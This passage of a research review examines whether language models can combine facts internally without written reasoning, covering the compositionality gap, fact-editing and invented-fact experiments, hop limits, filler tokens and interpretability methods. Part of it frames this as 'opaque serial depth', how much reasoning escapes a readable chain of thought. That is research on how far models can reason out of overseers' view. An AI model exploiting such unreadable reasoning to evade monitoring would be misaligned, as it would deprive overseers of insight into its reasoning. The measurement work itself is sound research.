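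If each recalled year has an independent error with standard deviation σ, comparing two dates of death gives Φ(*d*/(σ√2)) as before. The second question involves four years, so the variance doubles and accuracy is

P(correct) = Φ(*d* / (2σ)).

With σ = 5 and a gap of ten years, this predicts an accuracy of 92% on the simple question and 84% on the calculated one. With about 130 questions of each kind at that gap, the predicted difference would be twice its standard error. If the model instead recalls each year exactly with probability 0.9, and guesses the answer when it fails to recall any year it needs, accuracy should be 90.5% and 83% respectively, regardless of the gap.

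| Explanation | Who died later? | Who lived longer after winning? | Effect of reversing the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the more famous person | About 50% at every gap | About 50% at every gap | None |
| Picks by position | 50% on average | 50% on average | The answer changes |
| Uses a stored order of death dates | Rises with the gap | About 50% on average | Little, except on close pairs |
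| Combines rough values | Rises with the gap | Rises with the gap, but more slowly | Little, except on close pairs |
| Combines exact values | High at every gap | High at every gap, but slightly lower | None |

A model could also store separate orders for prize dates and death dates and subtract one position from the other. That would be a rough form of composition, because the model would still have to combine several pieces of information to get an answer that neither order contains.

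Success on the calculated question would be good evidence of latent multi-step reasoning, especially if the model's errors followed from wrong dates it had recalled. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a model may be able to compare two recalled dates but not also do two subtractions in the same forward pass. The tester can check this by supplying all four years in the prompt and still requiring an immediate answer. If the model still fails, the arithmetic is too hard for it, and the test is weak evidence about how it handles simpler comparisons.

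## How can a composed answer be told from a memorised one?

To compare two ages, a model can recall both at the same time, but in the question about Tesla and radon the second hop has to wait for the first. To answer by composition, the model must know both facts and also manage to join them. Write *p*₁ and *p*₂ for how often it gets each hop right when asked separately, *c* for how often it joins two facts that it knows, and *s* for the share of questions it gets right by memory or guessing. Then

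two-hop accuracy = *p*₁ · *p*₂ · *c* + *s*.

For example, Claude Opus 4 scored 31% on the two-hop questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. Suppose it knows 95% of the first hops and 90% of the second, and gets 3% of the questions right by memory or guessing. Then

*c* = (0.31 − 0.03) / (0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 0.33,

so it joins about a third of the pairs of facts it knows. If it joined all of them, it would score 88.5%, so missing knowledge explains only a small part of its failures.

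The formula assumes that knowing one fact is unrelated to knowing the other, but this assumption hardly affects *c* when both rates are high. The model must know both facts in 85% to 90% of cases, which puts *c* between 0.31 and 0.33. The value of *s* affects *c* far more. If memory and guessing produced right answers to 15% of the questions instead of 3%, *c* would fall to 0.19, and if they produced all 31%, it would be zero. Testers can't work out *s* from a two-hop score, so they have to prevent the model from answering from memory or find errors that memory would not produce.

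### The compositionality gap

In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues named this shortfall the compositionality gap. It is usually reported as the share of questions a model gets wrong when the two hops are combined, out of those for which it gets both hops right separately. If *s* were zero, the gap would be 1 − *c*, or 67% in the example above.

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured the gap in newer models on four tasks, such as going from a book to its author's year of birth. The gap shrank from 72% in a Llama 3 model with one billion parameters to 39% in one with 405 billion, but it did not shrink between 70 billion and 405 billion. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 41% for DeepSeek-V3. Two reasoning models from the same companies had gaps of 18% and 31% when they could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering.

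A small gap doesn't always mean that a model composes well. Khandelwal and Pavlick ask for the city where the maker of the Toyota Alphard has its headquarters. The company and the city are both called Toyota, so a model that stopped after the first hop would still be right. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses a chain from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, which a model could easily complete without retrieving France.

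### Inherited errors

The francium answer described earlier is an inherited error because the model's mistake in the first hop, giving Tesla's age at death as 87, carries over to the second.

To look for inherited errors, a tester would ask for many first-hop facts in several wordings and keep those that the model consistently gets wrong. The tester would then check that the model knows the second hop from the wrong value, in this case that element 87 is francium, and finally ask the combined question. The tester would also ask the combined question of models that give the right age, to see how often they say francium anyway.

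The main difficulty is that good models make few first-hop errors. With the figures above, 1,000 questions would yield 50 wrong first hops. The model would know the next fact for about 45 of these and combine the two steps in about 15. The number could be lower still, since this estimate assumes that a model can use an uncertain belief as easily as a confident one.

The closest published test is probably in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (2023). Chen, Phang and colleagues replaced one step of a question with the model's own answer to that step and checked whether the final answer stayed the same. If a model names *Everything Everywhere All at Once* as the best movie of 2022, it should give the same running time for "the best movie of 2022" as for that title. Versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4 were often inconsistent.

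However, these results provide little evidence about composition. Chen and colleagues' definition counts a model as consistent only if its answer to the first step is correct. It treats a final answer that follows from a wrong first step as an inconsistency, because a wrong value and the right one should not lead to the same final answer. This is reasonable for measuring reliability, but it counts inherited errors, which are the best evidence of composition, as failures. No published study seems to have tried the francium test on a large set of wrong beliefs in a current model.

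Another kind of error, in which the model gives the intermediate answer, is easier to find. In the study with the Eiffel Tower question, three models with one to two billion parameters answered nearly all the individual hops in 20 chains correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions in their first wording. Their typical mistake was of this kind, such as answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Memorising the whole answer would not explain this mistake. The model may have completed the first hop and then failed at the second, but Hamlet is the Prince of Denmark, so a simple association between the two names would produce the same mistake.

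### Changing one fact

Researchers can create wrong beliefs, rather than search for them, by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a small amount of new text. Suppose they teach a model that a French woman is now a citizen of Japan, then ask who her country's head of state is. A model that composes should name the Emperor of Japan, an answer it cannot have memorised because the combination is fictional. A model that has memorised an answer to the whole question should still name the French president.

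In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) tried this with 213 questions on three models of seven to eight billion parameters. After fine-tuning on each new fact and six paraphrases, the models could repeat the fact 97 to 100% of the time, and they already knew 86 to 91% of the second hops. But their two-hop answers followed the new fact only 30% of the time, compared with 51 to 54% for the same kinds of question about their original facts. By the formula, *c* was at most about 0.36 for the edited facts. In 25 to 56% of their errors, the models gave the new intermediate answer instead of the final one, such as "Japan" when the question asked for a head of state.

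A further experiment makes it unlikely that the models' two-hop answers failed to follow the edit mainly because they were memorised. Shi took the vector that a model normally forms when it reads "Japan" and inserted it, partway through the layers, where the question mentions the woman's country. Accuracy on one version of the questions rose from 21–28% to 54 or 55% in Qwen2.5, and to 35–51% in the other two models. The models could therefore still take the second hop, but fine-tuning had taught them to say "Japan" without giving the later layers a usable representation of Japan. So an answer that follows an edit is good evidence of composition, but failure to follow one is only weak evidence of memorisation.

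Shi then changed the training so that a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of [this woman]" would produce nearly the same vector as "Japan". The two-hop answers now followed the new fact 62 to 71% of the time, more often than they followed the models' original facts. But this method does part of the first hop for the model, by training it to form the intermediate answer in the right place. The result is therefore better evidence that models can do the second hop than that they do both hops unaided.

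The scoring was also lenient. A reply could run to ten tokens and counted as correct if it contained the right name anywhere, so "Japan, Naruhito" would pass even though it includes the intermediate answer. Under a stricter score, which rejects replies that mention the intermediate answer or the old answer, the models correctly answered only 30 to 37% of questions about their original facts. Shi's method reached 45 to 53%, and none of the existing methods in the main comparison exceeded 27%.

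It matters which fact the researchers change, because if they change the second one, for example by teaching the model that Japan has a different head of state, the right answer is the name the model has just practised. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 81 to 89% on questions like this, which made up 241 of the 300 two-hop cases in the set Shi used for Qwen2.5, but the model may just have been repeating the new name. After the same fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 kept only 42% of its previously correct answers to similar questions about other subjects, which suggests that it was also giving the new names where they were wrong.

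### Facts that never appear together

Yang and colleagues built SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 two-hop questions, by removing questions that a model could answer from memory or by a shortcut. Unlike model editing, this method doesn't change the model under test.

If the first and last items in a chain appear in the same training document, a model may link them directly and skip the intermediate answer. Yang and colleagues therefore searched about 4.8 billion documents and excluded questions whose first and last items appeared together. They searched public collections of text because most companies do not release their training data, so the items could still appear together in training documents that the search did not cover.

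The researchers also removed questions in which a name gives away the intermediate answer. A model asked for the national anthem of the country where the University of Washington is located could guess the United States from the word "Washington". The researchers gave two inexpensive models only the name, asked them to guess the intermediate answer, and dropped the question if either was right. They kept questions about the International Graduate School of English, which is in South Korea, and Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel. A model that guessed from the school's name would probably choose an English-speaking country, so its mistake would be recognisable.

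Their measure, latent composability, is the share of two-hop questions that a model answers correctly among those for which it knows both hops. It equals one minus the compositionality gap, and it should be close to *c* if the filters have reduced *s* to almost zero.

For the best models, composability was 83 to 85% when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 6 or 7% when it was a year. Over the whole set, in which country questions are evidently a small minority, it was about 8%, compared with 92.8% when the models could write out their reasoning. Immediate answers scored about three times as high on a test open to shortcuts as on SOCRATES. Much of the apparent success on earlier tests could therefore have come from shortcuts rather than composition.

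### Why countries are easier than years

The filters applied to both kinds of question, so memory alone is unlikely to explain the contrast. One possible reason is that models get more practice using a country as an intermediate step. People often write about the capital of someone's home country or the language spoken there, but rarely about who won a Nobel Prize in the year someone was born.

Another possibility is that the network has only a rough idea of the year at the point where it needs it, even if it can state the year exactly when asked. The earlier sections showed that a rough value is often enough for a comparison, but a near miss is useless for looking something up. If the internal estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the chance that it rounds to the right year is

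P(right year) = 2Φ(0.5/σ) − 1.

With σ = 6, this is 6.6%, about what Yang and colleagues found. A model with the same noise would still be right 99% of the time when comparing two years 20 apart.

A tester could look at the wrong answers to check whether they come from an imprecise intermediate number. If the model's estimate of the year has a standard deviation of six years, it would be within two years of the truth 32% of the time, so many wrong answers should be the laureates of neighbouring years. In the Tesla question, a model that knows he died at 86 would sometimes answer astatine or francium, elements 85 and 87. If the difficulty is instead a lack of practice with the second hop, there is no particular reason for the mistakes to cluster this way, and they might be famous laureates or the year itself.

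Models can sometimes answer multi-step questions even when the intermediate answer is a number. Gemini 3 Pro later scored 60% on a set of questions, most of which have a number as the intermediate answer.

### Teaching a model invented facts

The surest way to rule out a memorised answer is to test the model on invented facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, made up 693 chains of facts about fictional people, such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing". They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on 30 paraphrases of each fact. The training also included the two-hop question and its answer for 450 of the chains, to teach the models the task, but only the separate facts for the other 243.

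The models learned the facts and could usually combine them in writing, but they did no better than chance on the 243 chains when they had to answer immediately. In the two models whose probabilities the researchers could examine, the right city was no more likely than a city picked at random from the other answers, so stricter or more lenient scoring would have made no difference.

Llama did better when both facts about a chain appeared in the same training document. But such a document puts Russ and Showing side by side, so the model can learn to link them directly, which weakens the result as evidence of composition. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge this. Llama also had some success when the prompt supplied the facts, mixed in with those from ten other chains, but this required it only to join the facts, not to recall them.

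A later experiment kept the first fact fictional but used a real one for the second. For example, the researchers taught Llama that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. (Martin Odersky did.) Over 17 sets of such facts, Llama knew more than 99% of the first hops and about 65% of the second, and answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. If none of these answers were guesses,

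*c* = 0.20 / (0.99 × 0.65) ≈ 0.31.

Nobody had ever written about Hassan-Virtanen's favourite language or its creator, so Llama could not have memorised the answers. Its results were clearly above chance, though some correct answers could have been lucky guesses.

This experiment changed the paper's conclusion. The 2024 version reported that models completely failed to combine separately learned facts, and suggested that this might be a fundamental limitation of language models. It also reported that frontier models scored zero on more than half the categories of real-world question, and attributed their successes elsewhere to memory or to facts that had appeared together in training. The 2025 version dropped "curse" from the title and concluded that models can perform latent two-hop reasoning as long as they learned one of the facts naturally. Models still perform at chance when both facts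 are invented, but that result no longer supports a general claim about what models can do.

### Why knowing both hops is not enough

Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one natural fact made such a difference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible answer in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer network from scratch on 40,000 meaningless facts, each linking two of 2,000 symbols. Most of these facts could also appear in two-hop training questions, but the network saw 5% of them only on their own. They then tested the network on new two-hop questions made from both kinds of fact, and also tried a looped network with two passes.

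| Facts practised in two-hop questions | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Perfect | 100% |
| Only the second | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Only the first | Near chance | 97% |
| Neither | Near chance | 84% |

The standard network could use a new first hop, but not a second hop that it had seen only as a separate fact. The reason seems to be where the network stores facts. In a one-hop question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers pass it on. In a two-hop question, the intermediate answer is ready only after the fifth layer, too late for the layers that hold the second fact. Training on two-hop questions stores another copy of that fact higher up, in a form that the upper layers can use.

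Looping gives the network another chance to use the lower layers. Rohan Subramani suggested that this might be helping GPT-6 Astra, and Zhang and colleagues show that it can work in a small network. Looped networks correctly answered 62 to 79% of ordinary-language questions about real facts when the second hop had not been practised in two-hop questions.

The same account would explain why the models tested by Balesni and colleagues failed with the invented fact about Hay's birthplace, because they had never used it as a second hop. Llama learned from ordinary text that Odersky created Scala, and that text probably includes sentences that use the fact as a second hop, which would explain why Llama sometimes succeeded. The account would also fit the contrast between countries and years. Nobody has checked either explanation against the training data.

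*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with invented biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li, with a friend and an enemy added for each person. The networks could recall 97% of the individual facts, but were right only about 1% of the time when asked, for example, for the birthday of someone's friend. Adding two-hop statements about some of the people to the training text raised accuracy for those people to as much as 76%. Accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1 or 2% in networks with 124 million to 774 million parameters.

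Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about a person only if that person has appeared in two-hop text. That conclusion may be too strong, because people in the second group had friends and enemies only within that group, so neither hop had been trained in two-hop text. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that training the second hop this way might have been enough, and Llama correctly answered some questions about people who had appeared only in single facts. The 76% may not reflect composition either, since the training text contained two-hop statements about the same people. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the networks learned associations specific to each person instead of a general ability to combine facts.

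### Invented facts or natural ones?

Testing a model on invented facts rules out a memorised answer, but the model may not store those facts as it stores facts from its original training. Balesni and colleagues argue that the two kinds are similar in at least one respect, because models that learn "A is B" often can't infer "B is A", whether the fact is natural or fine-tuned. Shi's results suggest that differences in storage still matter. When Shi repeated the experiment with fictional people and real second facts, Llama answered 17% of the two-hop questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 49% after the alternative training. It could have reached at most about 67%, its score when the question named the intermediate answer. Both runs used the same model and facts, so most of the original failure came from how the training had stored the facts.

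A model has stored natural facts normally, but the tester can never be certain that it has not also stored the answer. Testers can reduce this risk by removing questions when they find a document that mentions both ends of the chain. However, the remaining questions mostly involve obscure combinations, and a model might be better at joining facts it has met more often. In one version of the test that includes the Tesla question, Claude Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52% when the questions used better-known facts, either because those facts were easier to join or because the model remembered more of the answers.

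A test with invented facts is therefore likely to underestimate *c*, and one with natural facts is likely to overestimate it. Using an invented first fact and a natural second one is a reasonable compromise, because it rules out a memorised answer but leaves the second, harder hop as the model originally learned it.

A tester could easily adapt the Tesla question by inventing several people, teaching a model their ages at death, and asking which element has each age as its atomic number. If one copy of the model learns that a person died at 79 and another learns that the same person died at 58, the first should answer gold and the second cerium. If this happens for many people and ages, the answers can't have been memorised. If it doesn't, the tester should try another way of teaching the ages before concluding that the model can't compose.

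## What happens as questions need more steps?

A tester can add a hop to a question by asking for a fact about its original answer. For example, instead of asking which US state was number (the atomic number of nickel) to join the union, the question can ask for that state's official flower. If a model works through hops one after another in a limited number of layers, its accuracy should fall as the chain gets longer. Accuracy should fall less when the model can recall all the facts in parallel, as when it sums several people's ages at death, because recalling several ages this way takes no more layers than recalling one.

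A fall by itself doesn't show that the network has run out of layers, because every hop is also another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a model knows all the facts, never guesses correctly, and joins each hop to the next with probability *c*, as in the two-hop formula. A question with *n* hops has *n* − 1 joins, so

accuracy = *c*ⁿ⁻¹.

A model that scores 60% on two hops should then score 36% on three and 22% on four, even if it has more layers than it needs. If long chains also require more layers than the model has, its accuracy on them should fall below this curve.

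### Chains of two, three and four facts

The earlier scores for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from a study that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, published around the turn of 2026. The first step in each of his questions is to find a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, someone's age at death or a US state's number of seats in the House of Representatives. The next step is to use that number to identify an element, a state by the order in which it joined the union, or the winner of a particular prize in the year 1900 plus the number. A longer question might go on to the state's motto or number of counties, or to the day of the month on which the prizewinner was born.

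Because Greenblatt used real facts instead of invented ones, he had to guard against models answering from memory or by guessing. He linked largely unrelated subjects so that a model was unlikely to have seen the whole chain. Both the intermediate and final answers had many possible values, so blind guessing rarely worked. He also left out years in which several people shared a prize and never used the same type of hop twice in one question.

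The models' failures don't seem to come from missing facts. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly. When it could write out its reasoning, it got 96.8% of the full questions right, and more than 95% at every chain length.

Immediate answers were much less accurate. The table compares measured scores on three hops with those the formula predicts from two hops. The filler here is the numbers from 1 to 300.

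| Model | Two hops | Three hops, predicted | Three hops, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 21% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, filler | 60% | 36% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, filler | 31% | 10% | 7% |

Gemini's three-hop scores are close to the predictions, so an extra join that sometimes fails is enough to explain the drop from two hops to three. Opus 4's scores are so low that guessing could account for most of them. GPT-4, a much older model, scored 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three.

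On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance, although the formula predicts 22% for Gemini with filler. A limit on layers would produce this kind of shortfall, but the four-hop questions may also contain harder links between steps. Many of them require the model to use a prizewinner's birthday or a state's number of counties to look up something else, which models probably get little practice at. In the three-hop questions, the birthday or number of counties is more often the final answer.

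Models can follow longer chains when they don't have to recall the facts. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables listing the possible answers at each hop, and repeated the tables and the question several times. The model then answered all two- and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of four-hop questions. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a lookup task of up to ten hops, while GPT-5.5 scored 63%.

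A ten-hop lookup may take fewer than ten sequential steps. If the prompt contains all the links, a network can join neighbouring links in parallel, then join the results. Each round doubles the length of the joined pieces, so four rounds are enough for ten hops. This is much harder with facts from memory, because the network would have to retrieve what follows from every possible intermediate answer before computing the actual one.

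### Facts that a model can recall in parallel

In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without written reasoning. On Manifold, a prediction market, he asked whether models could answer two test questions by 2026. One was to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died, and the other was to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

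Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got the sum right in all 128 attempts. On the element question, Opus 4.5 was wrong every time, while Gemini was right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without.

A single question could be unusually easy or hard, so Greenblatt also tested larger sets of similar questions. Opus 4.5 gave the right total for 85.7% of sums of two recalled facts, and Gemini for 89.0%. When the models had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, their scores dropped to 7.3% and 36.0%. If the two sets were otherwise equally difficult, Opus 4.5 completed the last hop only about 9% of the time when it had the right sum, and Gemini about 40%. Gemini's 40% is lower than its 60% on ordinary two-hop questions, perhaps because doing the addition first left fewer layers for finding the element.

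This is good evidence that needing the result of an earlier step, as in the Tesla question, adds more difficulty than the number of facts does.

With longer sums, models were again better at adding *N* facts than at following a chain of *N* hops, though by less than Greenblatt had expected. This may be partly because a sum is right only if every number in it is right. If a model recalls each number correctly 95% of the time, it will recall all the numbers in a six-fact sum correctly only 74% of the time, and it still has to add them.

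### When a near miss is informative

In Greenblatt's results, wrong answers to sums were often close. With six facts to add, 75% of Gemini's answers were within 10 of the correct total, even though the typical total was 288 and many were much larger.

Guessing would not produce this pattern. If the totals were spread evenly between 200 and 400, for example, a model that always answered 300 would come within 10 only about a tenth of the time. Gemini is also unlikely to have memorised so many arbitrary sums. It must have used most of the numbers, because leaving out one person's age at death would usually make the total wrong by several dozen. Greenblatt noticed, though, that the answers tended to be too low, especially for sums of three or four facts, and suggested that the model sometimes skips one.

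The near misses could come from imprecise recall or imprecise addition. If each recalled number had an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the error in the total would have a standard deviation of σ√6. A σ of just under four would then put about 75% of totals within 10 of the correct answer. Gemini might instead have recalled all six numbers exactly and added them roughly. A tester could check this by putting the six numbers in the prompt and asking for an immediate total.

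Sums are useful here because addition preserves the size of an error. If a model recalls one age as 87 instead of 86, its total will be off by one. In a chain that uses the age as an atomic number, the same mistake produces francium instead of radon, and the names don't show that the model was nearly right. Greenblatt therefore expected to learn little from the wrong answers to his chains. The numerical answers were mostly birthdays or numbers of counties, and there is no reason to expect the wrong person's birthday to be close to the right one.

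A tester can still identify the error if each final answer corresponds to only one intermediate answer, as francium does to atomic number 87. Many prizewinners could have a birthday on the 14th, so the tester can't work backwards from that date to a particular prizewinner.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

If a model's accuracy improves when meaningless tokens follow the question, the model may be using the extra positions to work on the question. These filler tokens don't lengthen the path from the bottom layer to the top. Researchers call the length of that path opaque serial depth. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* treats it as the length of the longest path through the computation that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as a written chain of thought.

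The gains in the table fit this limit. Filler raised Gemini's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions, but Gemini still could not answer four-hop questions. The two gains are also consistent with each other, since the formula predicts that raising the chance of each join from 0.46 to 0.60 would raise the three-hop score from 21% to 36%. So filler seems to make each join more reliable without increasing the number of joins the network can make. One possible reason is that the network attempts the same join at several positions, which gives it more than one chance to get it right.

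Repeating the question works about as well as filler, and better for some weaker models. On roughly 900 fairly easy competition mathematics problems, either method raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. The filler's content hardly mattered in this test, since rows of dots gave 50% and placeholder Latin text gave 51%.

Greenblatt found that filler improved Opus 4.5's answers, while changing how the prompt described the filler made almost no difference. So the improvement probably doesn't come from the model being encouraged, without any extra computation, by a prompt saying it would have extra space to process the problem. The effect of repeating the question is harder to interpret. When Opus 4.5 saw no solved examples, repeating the question five times raised its score on sums of two facts from 64.7% to 84.7%, almost as high as with both examples and repeats, so repetition may help partly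 by making the task clearer.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) replicated the filler effect in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Recall a name, then give one of its letters | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

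The filler helped only when it came after the question. This is expected if the network uses the extra positions to work on the question, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so filler placed before the question cannot use any information from it. Scrambled sequences of letters or numbers helped less than ordered ones.

The chain of equations surprisingly gained most from filler, even though each equation needs the result of an earlier one and extra positions add no layers. Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate values inside DeepSeek V3 appeared in the same order with filler as without it, from lower layers to higher ones. The filler had spread the work of one pass over more positions. When DeepSeek V3 got a sum of two facts wrong, the network typically contained both numbers but not their total, so more room to recall the facts would not have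 helped much.

An improvement with filler is still weak evidence that a model is working through the steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models and found gains of up to 13 percentage points, but the results depended on the model, the task and the filler. Every kind of filler helped Qwen3-235B count the variables in code, but none helped it with multi-step arithmetic. On multiplication, the kinds of filler that did the most harm with no solved examples in the prompt helped the most with five or ten.

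In one experiment, Baherwani and colleagues stopped the filler positions from attending to anything before them, which left those positions with no access to the question. Filler still improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication without solved examples, so it must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention. Filler can also disrupt a model's behaviour. Lists of animals or fruits reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from about 90% to almost zero, as the model switched from short answers to long ones.

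Astra's results are similarly mixed. In competition mathematics, counting to 500 raised its score by 12.4 points from 77.1%, eliminating more than half of its errors. Filler added up to 4.5 points on a task called "hash", where Astra started at 20.4%. But on a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming, counting to 10 lowered its score by 14.2 points from 92.5%. Filler made no noticeable difference on three of the other tasks, but Astra already scored at least 99% on those, so it had almost no room to improve.

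### Removing hops from a single question

If each length uses different questions, the longer ones may also contain harder facts. Rohan Subramani largely avoided this problem in September 2026 by shortening a single question step by step. The shortest version asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. The next version replaces "Belgrade" with the national capital farthest downstream on the Danube. A longer one describes the Danube as the longest river flowing through Ulm, and the longest version describes Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace.

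All four versions have the same answer, so a preference for a particular answer can't explain why one version is harder than another. Subramani left the answer out of his post to keep it out of training data. He gave the questions to GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and told both to answer immediately.

| The question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|
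| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Einstein | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Astra's accuracy falls each time the question gets longer. The difference in accuracy between the Danube and Ulm questions could easily be due to chance, but the drop from 62% to 20% is nearly four times its standard error. Einstein's birthplace is well known, so Astra probably didn't fail for lack of that fact. It may have run out of layers after about five steps, including the letter-counting. Its remaining correct answers might be guesses, because most surnames have between four and ten letters, which leaves only about seven likely elements.

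The drop may have another cause. The question asks for an element and mentions Einstein, which may have led the model towards einsteinium, the element named after him. If many of the wrong answers were einsteinium, the drop would be weak evidence about the effect of the number of hops. Starting from a less famous person born in Ulm would be a better test.

Longer questions didn't always reduce accuracy. One prompt asked for a famous physicist and gave a single clue, that the grain in sake begins with the same three letters as the physicist's first name. Astra was right every time, even when the question replaced sake with the national alcoholic drink of the country whose flag is a red disc on a white field. Sol scored 0% and 5% on the two versions. The longer version appears to add two hops, but Astra might not have needed them, because the flag, the drink and the grain are all associated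 with Japan and the description may suggest rice directly.

Subramani wrote 24 prompts and sampled each one at least 20 times, for 540 samples per model. Astra never did worse than Sol. He estimates that Astra's limit is about four or five hops when at least one involves a fairly rare fact, compared with two or three for Sol. Before running the tests, he suspected that Astra's unusually good results on other immediate-answer tests came from training on the test problems. He no longer thinks this likely, because he made up many of the questions in his own tests.

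He acknowledges that the tasks are unrealistic and that he did not calculate error bars, and he suggests that someone else run a more systematic version with more models. The labels on his graphs may undercount the hops by one. He also accepts that Astra might skip steps on some questions, though he thinks this is unlikely for most. Repeated samples don't make up for the small number of questions, since 50 answers about Ulm mainly show how Astra handles that prompt.

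The instruction to answer immediately seems to work on other tasks too. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a later test that used it with long chains of arithmetic, and Astra again used no reasoning tokens. Testers can add steps to these chains one at a time without needing rarer facts.

### Learning to follow longer chains

Models may also struggle with long chains because their training included too few examples of them. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. They trained small networks from scratch on facts about fictional people, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on multi-hop questions with answers but no intermediate steps. They then tested the networks on new combinations of the same facts.

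With 500 people and 20 kinds of relationship, a 12-layer network learned two-hop questions from 20,000 examples. It needed about 200,000 examples for three hops and two million for four. On four-hop questions, it scored 100% with two million examples but only 6.3% with half as many. A smaller set of facts, with 250 people and 10 kinds of relationship, required 4,000 examples for two hops, 20,000 for three and 80,000 for four.

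Questions with more steps need more training examples mainly because the number of possible combinations grows. Twenty relationships can be combined in 400 ways over two hops, 8,000 over three and 160,000 over four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relationship in each of the first two hops, the network learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. These questions still required four facts, so the length of the chain did not explain the need for more examples.

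The networks also needed more layers for longer chains. The researchers varied the number of layers using the smaller set of facts, and gave each network an amount of training that was enough for a 12-layer network.

| Layers | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

The small networks needed three layers to score above 90% on two-hop questions and one more layer for each extra hop, up to five layers for four hops. Large language models use their layers much less efficiently. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 have about 60 layers, but without filler they failed 31 to 39% of the questions that asked for a letter of a recalled name. Large models have to store vastly more facts than the small networks, and they don't always store them where a later hop can use them.

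Yao and colleagues also prove that the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of hops for some sets of relationships. If *k* is the number of hops, the number of layers *L* must satisfy

*L* ≥ *k* / (8*pdH*),

where *p* is the number of bits used to store each value, *d* is the length of the vectors and *H* is the number of attention heads in each layer. The proof assumes that the person named in the question doesn't affect which words the network attends to.

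The bound is far too loose to explain the results in the table. The 12-layer network in the experiment has vectors of length 768 and 12 heads per layer. With 16-bit values, 8*pdH* is about 1.2 million, so the formula requires a second layer only when the chain has more than a million hops. The experiment therefore provides much better evidence than the proof does that networks of a realistic size need more layers for longer chains.

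Teaching shorter chains first greatly reduced the number of four-hop examples needed. A network that started with two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones, needed 100,000 four-hop examples instead of two million. Mixing all three kinds from the start helped only a little. The networks tested had at most 770 million parameters, so these numbers may be different for much larger models that have already learned from ordinary text.

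These results suggest another reason why current models fail on four-hop questions. People rarely write such questions with only the final answer, so a model could have enough layers but too few training examples. Training the same model on two-hop and then three-hop questions would help to separate the two explanations. If its accuracy on new four-hop questions then rose well above chance, it must already have had enough layers.

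Comparing Astra and Sol can't separate the effects of training and architecture, because the models probably differ in both. OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to greater general intelligence, and Fortune reported that OpenAI researchers said they limited the use of looping. Subramani finds the intelligence explanation unsatisfying, because some specific mechanism must let the model retrieve and combine more facts before it answers.

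## Do measurements inside the network agree with the behaviour?

To find the mechanism, researchers have to measure what the network computes between the question and the answer. If a model reaches the answer "radon" in steps, its middle layers should contain a representation of 86 before radon appears, and changing that representation should change the answer.

### Reading a state and changing it

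The logit lens is one tool for reading a layer's state as words. The network's final step turns the last vector into a probability for every token, and the logit lens applies the same step to a vector from a lower layer. If "86" is among the most likely tokens at a middle layer, the vector there probably contains information about 86. The lens can miss information that lower layers store in a different format. A newer method, Patchscopes, inserts the vector into an unrelated prompt and has the model generate a description of it in words.

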